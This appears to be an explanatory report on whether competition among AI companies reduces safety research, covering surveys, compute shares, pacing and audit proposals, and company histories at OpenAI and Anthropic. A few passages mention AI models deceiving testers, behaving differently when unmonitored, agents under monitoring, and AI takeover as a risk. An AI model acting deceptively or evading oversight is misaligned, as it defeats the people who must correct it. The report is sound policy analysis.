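Economists have studied risk-taking in contests for decades, and some of their studies bear more directly on competition because they compare contests with different incentives. According to Fernández Domingos and Han's review of this literature, people often take greater risks when doing so improves their standing relative to others, when they are unlikely to win, or when more of the reward goes to the winner. Taking risks when unlikely to win makes sense even for someone who dislikes risk, because a player who is sure to lose by playing safely gives up very little by gambling.

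The size of the effect depends on the rules of the contest and the player's gender, current rank, and results in earlier contests, so no single figure can be applied to AI companies. In the AI race game, risks also speed the player up and accumulate from round to round, which is not usually true of the risks in these contests.

Zizzo's 2002 patent-race experiment is closer in that respect, since its participants competed repeatedly under uncertainty about the technology. But a patent race mainly tests how much people invest to be first. Broader research on innovation has found an inverted-U relation, in which some competition encourages firms to innovate and very intense competition discourages them. If AI follows that pattern, adding rivals to an already crowded market could eventually slow capability research. The effect on safety research would still be unclear, since it might shrink as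 well.

People also tend to copy their opponents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if they cooperate. Many participants in experiments with this game behave as if they follow tit for tat, doing whatever the other player did last. This makes the copying result in the AI race game more believable, although that result was exploratory. The same habit could spread caution between developers if one of them visibly slowed down and the others followed.

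### What AI researchers want

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* covers the latest survey. The well-known finding that 70% of respondents want safety research to have more priority comes from the previous survey, conducted in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports that 2,778 people responded to that survey, all of whom had recently published at one of five major conferences or in a leading journal.

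Random subsets of these people received different questions, and 1,329 answered the one about safety. According to the paper's 2024 preprint, the question was how much priority society should give AI safety research, "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". The 70% combines the answers "more" and "much more". The question had two versions, and the answers to them did not differ significantly. One version gave examples of safety research that ranged from long-term existential risks to formal verification, the use of mathematical proof to check that a system behaves as specified. Two people who both wanted more safety research could therefore have had quite different work in mind.

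About 15% of the people invited took part. If 70% of them wanted more safety research but only 40% of those who didn't respond did, the figure for everyone invited would be about 45%. Grace and colleagues checked for this kind of nonresponse bias and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from groups they could identify, such as people from a particular region, less likely, but it doesn't directly show what the people who never answered thought.

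Earlier surveys suggest that support for prioritising AI safety grew before the present commercial race. In 2016, 47% of respondents wanted it prioritised more. The figure was 68% in a 2019 survey that asked "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which reported the 2019 result, acknowledges that the two surveys defined safety differently. AI Impacts found only a slight increase between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, although OpenAI released ChatGPT in that period and competition became much more visible.

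This stability is hard to interpret, because respondents in each survey compared the ideal amount of safety research with the amount at the time. Someone who wanted three times as much safety research as existed in 2016 would still answer "more" after the amount had doubled. The share could stay at 70% whether safety research grew quickly or shrank.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is closer to an opinion about the race, but a researcher could favour slowing down because the technology is dangerous, whether or not companies are competing to build it.

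In *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, Huo (2026) reports that some researchers told NPR, the American public radio network, that the leading companies were too focused on racing to build more capable systems while safety fell behind. Interviews like these can reveal pressures that outsiders would miss, but they cannot establish how common the view is, since people with strong concerns are probably more willing to talk to a reporter.

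### Expert ratings of competitive dynamics

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 specialists and asked about competition. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. The researchers invited 826 experts through channels they could track, and 20% of them completed the survey. The other participants came through professional networks or nominated themselves.

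The experts rated 24 risks on a scale from 1 (negligible harm) to 5 (catastrophic harm). Competitive dynamics scored 3.49, tied for the highest score with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks. On average, the experts gave competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if companies and governments took no additional measures against AI risks. Catastrophes included events causing more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

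With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the estimate fell to 7%, one of the largest drops for any risk. The experts may think the race is unusually easy to moderate, but risks with higher starting estimates also had more room to fall. The survey did not specify the measures, so each expert may have pictured different ones.

The experts rated the severity of risks only in areas they considered themselves knowledgeable about. Specialists in a danger may worry about it more than other people do, and the study found some sign of this. When every panel member chose three top concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics did not rank in the top five.

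A more basic problem with using the rating as evidence about safety research is that the study's definition of competitive dynamics already assumes that competition makes releases less safe. It defined them as developers or states racing for advantage and so "increasing the risk they release unsafe and error-prone systems". Experts could say how much harm they expected from such a race, but they were not asked whether competition has this effect, let alone whether it takes staff or compute away from safety research. Many of them probably believe that it does, and some mentioned race pressures and first-mover advantages when explaining their ratings.

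### Other reasons for a shortage of safety research

Even if nearly all AI researchers correctly believed that more safety research was needed, competition might not be the cause of the shortage. *Expert Survey* (2025), which asked specialists to rank 105 areas of research on AI reliability and security, describes two obstacles that even a company with no rivals and a generous safety budget would face. Too few researchers have the necessary technical skills, and it is uncertain which research directions would reduce risk most for a given effort.

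In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025), who works for an AI insurance company, lists further causes of underinvestment in safety research. One is a race for market share. Others are that the research has high upfront costs and that much of the benefit goes to other developers, who can use the findings without having paid for them. Suppose a method for detecting deceptive models costs $10 million to develop and would save each of five developers $4 million in accidents. The method is worth $20 million to the industry, but no single developer would pay $10 million to save $4 million. This would be true even if the five sold different products and did not compete with one another.

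Overconfidence can have a similar effect. A founder who is certain that the company's models are safe will see little reason to study how they might fail, even without a competitor. Trout argues that such optimism is common in young industries with many venture-backed startups. Competition could make this optimism worse if investors favour the founders who promise the fastest progress.

These explanations call for different remedies. Training more researchers would help with a shortage of skills, and joint funding would help with findings that everyone can use. An agreement to slow down would do little for either, although it might give training and joint funding more time to work. The explanations also imply different patterns inside companies. If rivalry is the main cause, safety's share of staff and compute should fall when a competitor gains ground and recover when the pressure eases.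 If the main cause is a lack of skilled people, the share should stay low in both periods, and safety teams should have vacancies they cannot fill.

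## How laboratories divide compute, staff and publications

If competition pulls research toward capability, it should affect how companies divide their resources. Outsiders can seldom see that division, but Anthropic published part of its own on 17 September 2026. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development between 13 and 20 July went to safety research.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers how much R&D Claude performs and how well the company oversees its AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer. Wheatley's *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (2026) reports that the post came days after Amodei called for pacing, and that Anthropic described its methods so that other laboratories could use them. Anthropic included compute partly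 because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research.

### What the 6% covers

The 6% is a share of R&D compute, which excludes the compute that serves customers. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, Anthropic did not count work that improves both capability and safety as safety research. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, which are models that screen for dangerous content. The company therefore calls the 6% a conservative estimate.

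IT之家 reports that safety's share was about 12% within AI-driven R&D. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* instead gives 12% as AI-driven research's share of all R&D compute. If IT之家 is right, AI-driven work used at most about half of R&D compute, because 12% of half already equals safety's 6% share of the whole. If it used a quarter, safety's share of the remaining R&D would be only 4%. Large training runs, which use a great deal of compute and aim mainly at capability, may explain why safety's share is lower there.

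Anthropic's finances give a rough idea of how much of its compute lies outside R&D. On 26 October the company filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company submits before selling shares to the public. Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers. So 6% of R&D compute is probably between 3% and 6% of all Anthropic's compute. If the July share held throughout the half-year, and safety researchers' compute cost as much per hour as everyone else's, safety research used between about $270 million and $530 million of compute in those six months.

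### A small share of a fast-growing total

Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published by the research group Epoch AI, that OpenAI's compute spending triples each year. At Anthropic's fourfold rate, a company could halve safety's share of its compute spending every year and still double the amount it spends on safety compute.

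Suppose a company starts with 100 units of compute and gives 12 to safety research. Two years later it has 1,600 units and gives safety 3%, or 48 units. Safety compute has quadrupled, but all other compute has grown nearly eighteenfold, from 88 units to 1,552. Whether the company has become more careful depends on how safety problems grow. If a study of deception needs the same number of experiments whatever the model's size, 48 units is a large improvement on 12. If each more capable model brings new dangers and makes every experiment require more compute, safety research could still be falling behind.

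Buying extra compute for safety research, instead of taking it from capability research, is expensive. *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs reached 58% of revenue in the third quarter. Buying 10% more compute at the same price would cost almost 6% of revenue.

The supply of chips may also become a tighter limit. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the laboratories inside Google and Meta probably used less than half, so leading developers could still buy plenty of compute from others. If they come to use most of the world's supply, their growth will depend on how fast manufacturers can make chips. Using a chip for safety research would then more often mean taking it from capability research or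 customers.

Another pressure on the division would exist even without rivals. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (2026), Tadepalli uses a model in which progress in AI software is proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

where L is research labour, including work done by AI, and C is R&D compute. The gain from a little more compute is then proportional to (L/C)^0.55. If AI assistance doubles effective labour while compute stays the same, each extra unit of compute becomes about 46% more valuable. The company has to double its compute as well before that value returns to its old level. Tadepalli concludes that a company whose researchers get more help from AI has a strong incentive to increase R&D compute in proportion.

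The formula treats all software progress alike, but AI might help capability researchers more than safety researchers. Capability researchers can often check an idea by running a benchmark, whereas a good test for hidden dangerous behaviour may not exist yet. If AI does help capability researchers more, a company trying to get the most from each chip would shift compute toward capability research even if it had no competitors.

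### Why classification decides the answer

A hypothetical laboratory divides 100 units of R&D compute between four kinds of work. It spends 6 units on studying whether models deceive their testers, 6 on removing dangerous material from training data, 8 on building a better reward model, and 80 on everything else. Safety's share is 6% if only the deception studies count as safety research, 12% if the data filtering also counts, and 20% if the reward model does too.

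Proposals for pacing need a rule for such cases, because a limit on capability research won't work if companies can relabel that research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, list three requirements for a definition. First, restricting the activities it covers should substantially slow AI progress. Second, the slowdown should persist even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the restriction. Third, reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

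Counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would meet all three requirements. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition because it would let companies put their remaining compute into safety and give outsiders access to models, which spreads power and information about what the models can do. Their definition excludes "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development", although they would consider dropping either exclusion if it proved too hard to apply. They would rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss work that speeds up AI. They also treat activities that use very little compute as negligible.

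Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project draw a similar line in their proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026). They define capabilities compute as compute with any positive effect on capabilities, even if the work also improves safety. The main examples are experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models inside the company to support any of these. Dean and Larsen admit that many cases are hard to classify. Elsewhere in the proposal, they describe non-capabilities R&D as having "minimal" capability effects, which is a looser standard than having none.

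A reward model is the part of RLHF that predicts which answers people would prefer. Suppose a team stops its reward model from favouring confident falsehoods. The language model trained with it becomes more honest but also more useful to customers, so the project counts as capabilities work under Dean and Larsen's rule. Anthropic's method would also exclude it from safety research, because it serves both purposes. Many of the researchers doing it might still describe themselves as working on safety.

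Filtering pathogen-making instructions out of training data deliberately makes a model less capable in one area. But Dean and Larsen name data filtering as a central example of capabilities work, presumably because removing poor-quality text usually improves a model. An automatic classifier that looked only at the type of work would probably label the project as capabilities. A human reviewer who considered its effects might not, and Anthropic's method would probably allow it as safety research. Westover and Sheffield prefer false positives, which suggests treating the project as capabilities if the reviewer is unsure.

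Some tests check whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it. This testing should not count as capabilities work under either proposal, because it measures behaviour without improving the model. If engineers later turn the test scenarios into training tasks that also teach the model to work unsupervised for longer, the compute used for that training would count as capabilities work.

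These definitions work better for limiting capability research than for estimating how much safety research is done. Both proposals deliberately count some useful safety work as capabilities, so they understate the amount of safety research. But Westover and Sheffield also exclude narrow product development from capabilities, so a company could increase its non-capabilities share of compute through work unrelated to safety, such as designing a better invoicing assistant.

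### Logging and auditing compute

Under Dean and Larsen's scheme, each company would keep a database of all its workloads and the GPU-hours each one used. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI computation.) For an R&D job, the entry would include its owner, chip type, time, code and datasets. It would also link to the agent that started the job and to any jobs or agents the job started in turn. These records would let an auditor trace any connection between a supposed safety experiment and a later training run.

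Entries for customer use would record whether the company trained on the results. They would also include transcripts, unless the company had agreed not to keep the customer's data. The entry for a monitoring job would link to the work that the job monitored.

The company would then convert its chips to a common unit and use both AI and people to classify the jobs. It would also estimate how much compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment not yet in use. It would publish, perhaps every two weeks, how its compute was divided, its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.

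Dean and Larsen give an example to show what a disclosure might look like. The percentages are illustrations and do not measure any real company:

| Use of compute | Before reallocation | After reallocation |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The remaining 1–2% is customer use that feeds back into training. Non-capabilities R&D rises from 4% to 11% of all compute and from about 6% to 37% of R&D compute, and a company could truthfully advertise either increase.

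The published report would also describe a random sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, with larger projects more likely to appear. If a company disguised a capability project as safety work and the project used a tenth of the non-capabilities compute, 30 independent draws would include it at least once about 96% of the time. If it used 2%, the chance would fall to about 45%. Even if the project were included, a reader would have to recognise from a short description that it was really capability research.

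Dean and Larsen doubt that this basic version could reliably verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They worry particularly about misclassified work and about companies using compute outside the audited system. They want companies to face penalties for misreporting, first by including the disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 requires, and later through financial reporting or regulation. They argue that with further safeguards, auditors could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure.

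If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the entire non-capabilities R&D budget in the first column of the example. Auditors could confirm that capability research had fallen from two-thirds of compute to one-fifth, but not that safety research had doubled from 4% to 8%. That precision may be enough for pacing, whose main purpose is to limit capability research. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (a rapid acceleration driven by AI improving AI) by a year. They think this would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to prepare stronger measures.

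Competition also limits what auditors can tell the public. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had extensive access to Anthropic while studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They may be able to check the 6% figure without being allowed to publish enough for others to check it.

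### What other developers disclose

Public information about other developers mostly covers their safety practices, with little on how they divide their resources. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, published its *AI Safety Index* in July 2026. The index compares nine companies on 37 indicators, none of which measures a share of compute or staff. The closest are technical safety research and support for outside safety researchers, both in the "existential safety" category.

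Seven experts graded the companies using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and the companies' answers to a survey, which included nine questions on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The final grades are averages:

| Company | Overall | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | F | Yes |
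| Z.ai | D− | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | F | No |
| xAI | F | F | No |
| DeepSeek | F | F | No |
| Mistral | F | F | No |

The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. Answering was one of the indicators, and it gave reviewers more evidence to give credit for. A company that did a lot of safety research but told nobody about it would probably have scored badly, so the grades partly measure openness.

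The Institute's most direct finding about resources was that it saw "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, and it recommended building one. xAI did not answer the survey, so some of its staff may have worked on safety, but a substantial team would normally leave some public trace, such as papers or job advertisements. Among the Chinese companies, the Institute credited Z.ai with some safety research built into its products and said Alibaba had safety work in both its Qwen model team and its security team. It still gave both companies an F for existential safety, and neither description includes the number of people involved.

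The three companies with the highest grades also make the strongest models. Competition may still harm safety even though the firms most involved in the race do best. Leading firms have more money and face more scrutiny from governments and the press, and companies that are behind may feel more pressure to neglect safety, as some formal models predict. A single ranking of nine companies is too little evidence to separate these explanations.

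### Counting people and papers

Safety's share of a laboratory's staff can differ greatly from its share of compute. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers, of whom 150 work on safety, and each capability researcher uses three times as much compute as each safety researcher. Safety then has 15% of the staff but less than 6% of the compute. Both figures are accurate, but a company that wanted to look careful would publish the staff figure.

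The number of safety staff at a laboratory depends on how people who divide their time are counted. A laboratory might have 40 people on its safety teams and 200 product engineers who each spend a quarter of their time on safeguards. It has 40 safety staff if only team membership counts, 90 if time counts, and 240 if anyone who contributes counts. Counts based on public profiles or team pages will usually miss the engineers, while a company's own total might include all of them. A reorganisation that moved the safety team into product groups could reduce the first count to zero without changing anyone's work. It could also expose the team's members to more pressure from product deadlines, which none of the three counts would reflect.

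AI is also taking over work that staff used to do. Anthropic estimates that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家. The company's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of agent activity each week, and humans review only the 50 or so with the highest priority. A company could therefore greatly expand its monitoring, or give each safety researcher many more AI assistants, without hiring anyone. As AI does more of the work, compute should become a better measure of research effort than headcount.

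A company's papers are an even less reliable guide to how it divides its effort, because competition affects what it publishes. A new training method can help rivals, so the company has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Publishing a paper on how models deceive testers usually does the company less commercial harm and may improve its reputation. For example, if a laboratory completes 90 capability projects and 10 safety projects in a year, and publishes 10 capability papers and 8 safety papers, safety makes up 44% of its papers but only 10% of its projects. If fiercer competition then led it to stop publishing capability research, safety's share of its papers would rise to 100%.

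Across the whole field, the share of AI papers that concern safety depends on which papers count as safety and which count as AI. Searching for the word "alignment" would miss many papers on detecting unusual inputs, while searching for "robustness" would include work on recognising blurred road signs. Suppose researchers publish 50,000 AI papers in a year and 1,500 of them, or 3%, concern safety. If 10,000 of the papers study general-purpose models, and 1,200 of those concern safety, the share in the area most relevant to frontier developers is 12%. Counting papers also gives a short workshop paper the same weight as a result that took two years.

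### What a low share can reveal

A small compute budget rules out some safety research. Suppose a team wants to test a safety method by repeating a large training run that would use 30% of a quarter's R&D compute. If safety research receives 6%, the team would need the entire safety budget for five quarters. It would instead have to use smaller models or persuade the capability teams to include its method in a planned run. Persuading them is probably easier when the method also improves the product.

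Other safety work, such as interviewing users and planning responses to accidents, hardly needs compute and mostly takes people's time. Anthropic warns that the share of compute it spends on safety does not directly represent its overall safety effort, since safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models. A company could also raise that share by running wasteful experiments.

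Nobody knows what share of compute safety research should get. The answer depends on how much an extra unit of compute would reduce risk, and in Gan's model of a single laboratory it is very sensitive to that unknown. Doubling safety researchers' compute would achieve little if they have run out of promising experiments, but even a large share may be too small if good experiments are waiting months for chips. The length of that queue might be a better measure than the percentage of whether safety research is short of compute. Companies could report it fairly easily, although a laboratory that discouraged ambitious proposals would also have a short queue.

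Researchers would need comparable figures from several companies over a long period to check whether safety's share of compute falls when a competitor gains ground. They would also have to separate the effect of a rival's release from that of the company's own schedule, since capability compute rises during a large training run. Anthropic expects its published measurements to change if developers coordinated on pacing, which implies that the present lack of coordination affects how the company works. This is only weak evidence about safety's share of compute, because the remark applies to all three of its measurements.

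## Safety programmes and pledges under competition: company histories

Company histories show what happened to particular teams and promises as rivals advanced. They supplement compute figures, which show how a company divides its resources over a short period. Most of the well-documented cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because both made promises specific enough to compare with later events.

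### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team and gave it four years to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, led the team. They planned to build an AI system roughly as good at alignment research as a person, then run it on a very large scale. OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023 to this work.

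OpenAI pledged the team 20% of the compute it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. This was a fixed amount, so it would become a smaller share of the company's total compute as OpenAI's use grew. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units, so that the team was due 20, or 5 a year if spread evenly. If the company used 100 units in the first year and tripled its use every year after that, the team would get 5% of the first year's compute and less than 0.2% of the fourth year's. OpenAI did not publish the real amounts or say how it would calculate the 20%.

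Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team had never come close to receiving 20%, and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. Only about ten of the 48 months had passed, so OpenAI could in principle have supplied most of the compute later, when the team might have had an automated researcher to run, but by then the team no longer existed.

Sutskever and Leike had resigned in the middle of that month. Leike wrote on X that his team had sometimes struggled to get compute, and that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Altman replied, agreeing that the company had a lot more to do. OpenAI moved the team's remaining members into other research groups, a change it described as integrating safety more deeply into its research. Leike joined Anthropic later that month and continued similar work there.

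Leike's account fits the view that competition takes resources from safety research. OpenAI was short of chips, ChatGPT had a huge number of users, and Google was catching up. But the team might have had trouble getting chips even without competition, because its leader, Sutskever, had voted with other board members in November 2023 to dismiss Altman, the chief executive. Sutskever changed his mind within days and lost his own board seat.

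Both causes may have contributed, and the public record is not enough to separate them. OpenAI's internal records might be, if they showed whether the company refused as many requests from other long-term research groups. If it refused capability researchers with distant goals just as often, it was probably favouring products over research in general. Competition could still have caused that preference, but it would not be a specific bias against safety.

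### The closure of Mission Alignment

OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team in September 2024 under Josh Achiam, one of its safety researchers. In February 2026 the technology newsletter Platformer reported that the company had disbanded it. The team's six or seven members moved to other parts of the company, and Achiam became OpenAI's "chief futurist". A spokesperson attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company.

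The team's main job was to help employees and the public understand OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. It was not the company's main group for technical alignment research, though its name could suggest otherwise, so its closure differed from that of the Superalignment team. OpenAI still had alignment researchers after the closure and continued to publish their work. The closure is therefore weak evidence about how much compute or staff time safety research received.

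It may reveal more about who inside the company had the job of raising awkward questions. In October 2024, OpenAI had also closed its AGI Readiness team, which advised on whether the company and the world were prepared for AGI. People who do such work from inside a product group probably have less freedom to criticise that group's plans, though they may learn about them earlier. A company can also have good reasons, unrelated to its competitors, for closing a team of seven.

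### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities could be, and listed the safeguards each level required. If its models were about to become more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, Anthropic would pause training more powerful ones until the safeguards caught up.

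This promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed Anthropic to loosen the restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Under a 2024 revision, Anthropic might also lower its requirements if a competitor was about to pass a dangerous capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the total risk. It would have to acknowledge that risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

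In the third version, from February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay only while it believes it is well ahead of its rivals. Previously, it would pause regardless of what they were doing, unless it invoked an exception. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* quotes the new promise to delay development and deployment as needed "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

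That condition may seldom hold. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that the leading US companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Whether the promise applies therefore depends on whether Anthropic itself considers a few months a significant lead.

Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change. It argued that if careful developers paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors were "blazing ahead". This case is therefore much better evidence of competitive pressure than the end of Superalignment, where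 OpenAI denied giving safety less priority.

The company gave other reasons too. Tests often couldn't establish whether a model had passed a capability threshold. Governments had been slower to regulate than Anthropic had hoped in 2023. A single company probably could not implement some of the security measures that the old policy implied for more dangerous models, because they would require help from national security agencies. A company that promises to pause until it does something it cannot do alone has in effect promised to stop, and Anthropic might have wanted to drop that commitment even if the industry had been moving more slowly.

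A less charitable explanation is that the promise was easy to keep in 2023, when models were far from the thresholds, and became hard to keep just as it was about to apply. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that all the AI companies "succumb to the incentives". He blames them for the race itself, arguing that it might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

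Anthropic resisted some commercial pressure in those weeks by refusing to let the US Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department cut its use of Claude and labelled the company a supply chain risk, and hours later OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. Anthropic lost business, and the department still got a supplier. This resembles Anthropic's argument for dropping the unconditional pause, since in both cases a rival can do what a careful company declines to do.

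### Moving resources from one safety project to another

The 2026 policy introduced a public list of dated safety goals, which Anthropic calls its Frontier Safety Roadmap. The company hopes publishing the goals will act as a "forcing function" that makes its departments work together. Anthropic can change the goals, but it says it will try not to weaken them merely because it failed to meet them.

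One set of Anthropic's goals covered two ambitious security projects. The first was a prototype of how its research would work under extreme security, including networks cut off from the internet. The second was a way to prove that an answer came from a particular set of model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. On 5 May 2026, ten days before the first phase was due, Anthropic postponed that phase to 30 September.

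Anthropic missed the deadline, but it had moved the staff to another security goal, a long list of ordinary improvements that make its models harder to steal or tamper with. It judged that these would do more for safety than the original plan, and early discussions had made it doubt that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. Counting the missed deadline as a loss for safety would leave out these reasons. In October, Anthropic reported that it had broadly completed the first phase of both projects, although it had not focused on matching physical security controls.

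Competition may still have influenced the decision indirectly. Anthropic cares about what is feasible within one or two years because it expects powerful AI by then, and a slower race would leave more time for both projects. But the postponement didn't move anyone from safety to capability research, which nobody could have known from the missed deadline alone.

Data retention is harder to classify. Records of how customers use a model help a company investigate misuse, but many businesses want a guarantee that it will keep none. In May Anthropic wrote that it was undertaking a major project to improve its data retention for certain future models, for safety reasons. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), Shaya Zarkesh, who used to lead a research infrastructure team at Anthropic, writes that the company decided to drop its zero-retention option and then reversed the decision. He lists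 this among the cases where safety policy gave way to competitive pressure. His explanation is plausible, since customers who want zero retention can buy a rival's model, but privacy is also a legitimate reason to want it.

### Two departures and the "race to the top"

Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned in September 2026. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that he then accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives in a series of social media posts. His accusation against the whole industry shows that at least one person close to the work thought the race unacceptable, but it does not by itself show that Anthropic took resources away from safety research.

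Zarkesh had left shortly before Coxon, and published his letter on 26 November. He believes that Anthropic attracts altruistic people and that Amodei sincerely cares about the world. His main argument is that this sincerity makes competition harder to resist. If staff believe their company is more likely than its rivals to do good, keeping it ahead looks altruistic, even when that means compromising on safety. He was disturbed by how much justification any decision that risked falling behind seemed to need.

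He traces the effect through the company's strategy. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capability research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see a push toward recursive self-improvement as desirable. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems help build more capable successors. Each step could have been reasonable given what the company knew at the time, but every step went in the direction that competition favoured, and together they took the company far from where it began.

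Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race by advancing the frontier, by giving Chinese developers outputs they can use to train their own models, and by pressuring OpenAI and Google. He also argues that a company that justifies its speed by distrusting its competitors has a reason to keep distrusting them, because a more favourable view of them would weaken its case for moving fast. This makes cooperation harder. According to EconoTimes' *Former Anthropic Researcher Says AI Safety May Require Trust Among Rival Labs* (2026), he argues that setting an example has little effect on other companies unless the companies trust each other.

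His letter is more persuasive because it includes evidence on the other side. Zarkesh credits Anthropic with useful alignment research, with work on regulation and with sacrifices that no rival had agreed to match. He also says that the company recently moved a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. It did so during its most intense race so far, so competition does not always pull staff toward capability research.

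Amodei answers this kind of criticism with what he calls the "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argues that a company that behaves responsibly can use market forces to make its rivals do the same. Rivals can copy the safety techniques it publishes, and they may have to copy its practices to attract the best staff. He distinguishes this from rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

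In recruitment, for example, Amodei asks candidates who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom. He also admits to a "real tension", because a leading company has more power to improve its rivals' practices but also accelerates the whole field. He maintains that Anthropic's record supports the strategy, since the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

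In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replies that the race to the top makes other companies race toward superintelligence as well as toward better practices. He considers this a poor trade because he believes even the best current practices are inadequate. He adds that the case for leading is weaker because Amodei concedes that the strategy still works for a company in second place. He also suspects that some job candidates name a practice because they hope to fit in at Anthropic, which would give rivals a false idea of what attracts staff.

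Some of the record supports Amodei. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both published frameworks resembling Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy within nine months of its first version. But companies can also copy exceptions. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made a similar exception the year before. Copying can therefore raise or lower standards, and the most careful company doesn't have to be in the lead for others to copy it.

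### Proposals to slow down in 2026

By September 2026, leaders of the main competitors were asking for AI to be developed more slowly. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published an essay on 6 September warning that alignment and monitoring were still too weak for companies to keep scaling at full speed for long. Mink reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown* that Pachocki wanted voluntary safety commitments to become mandatory standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies.

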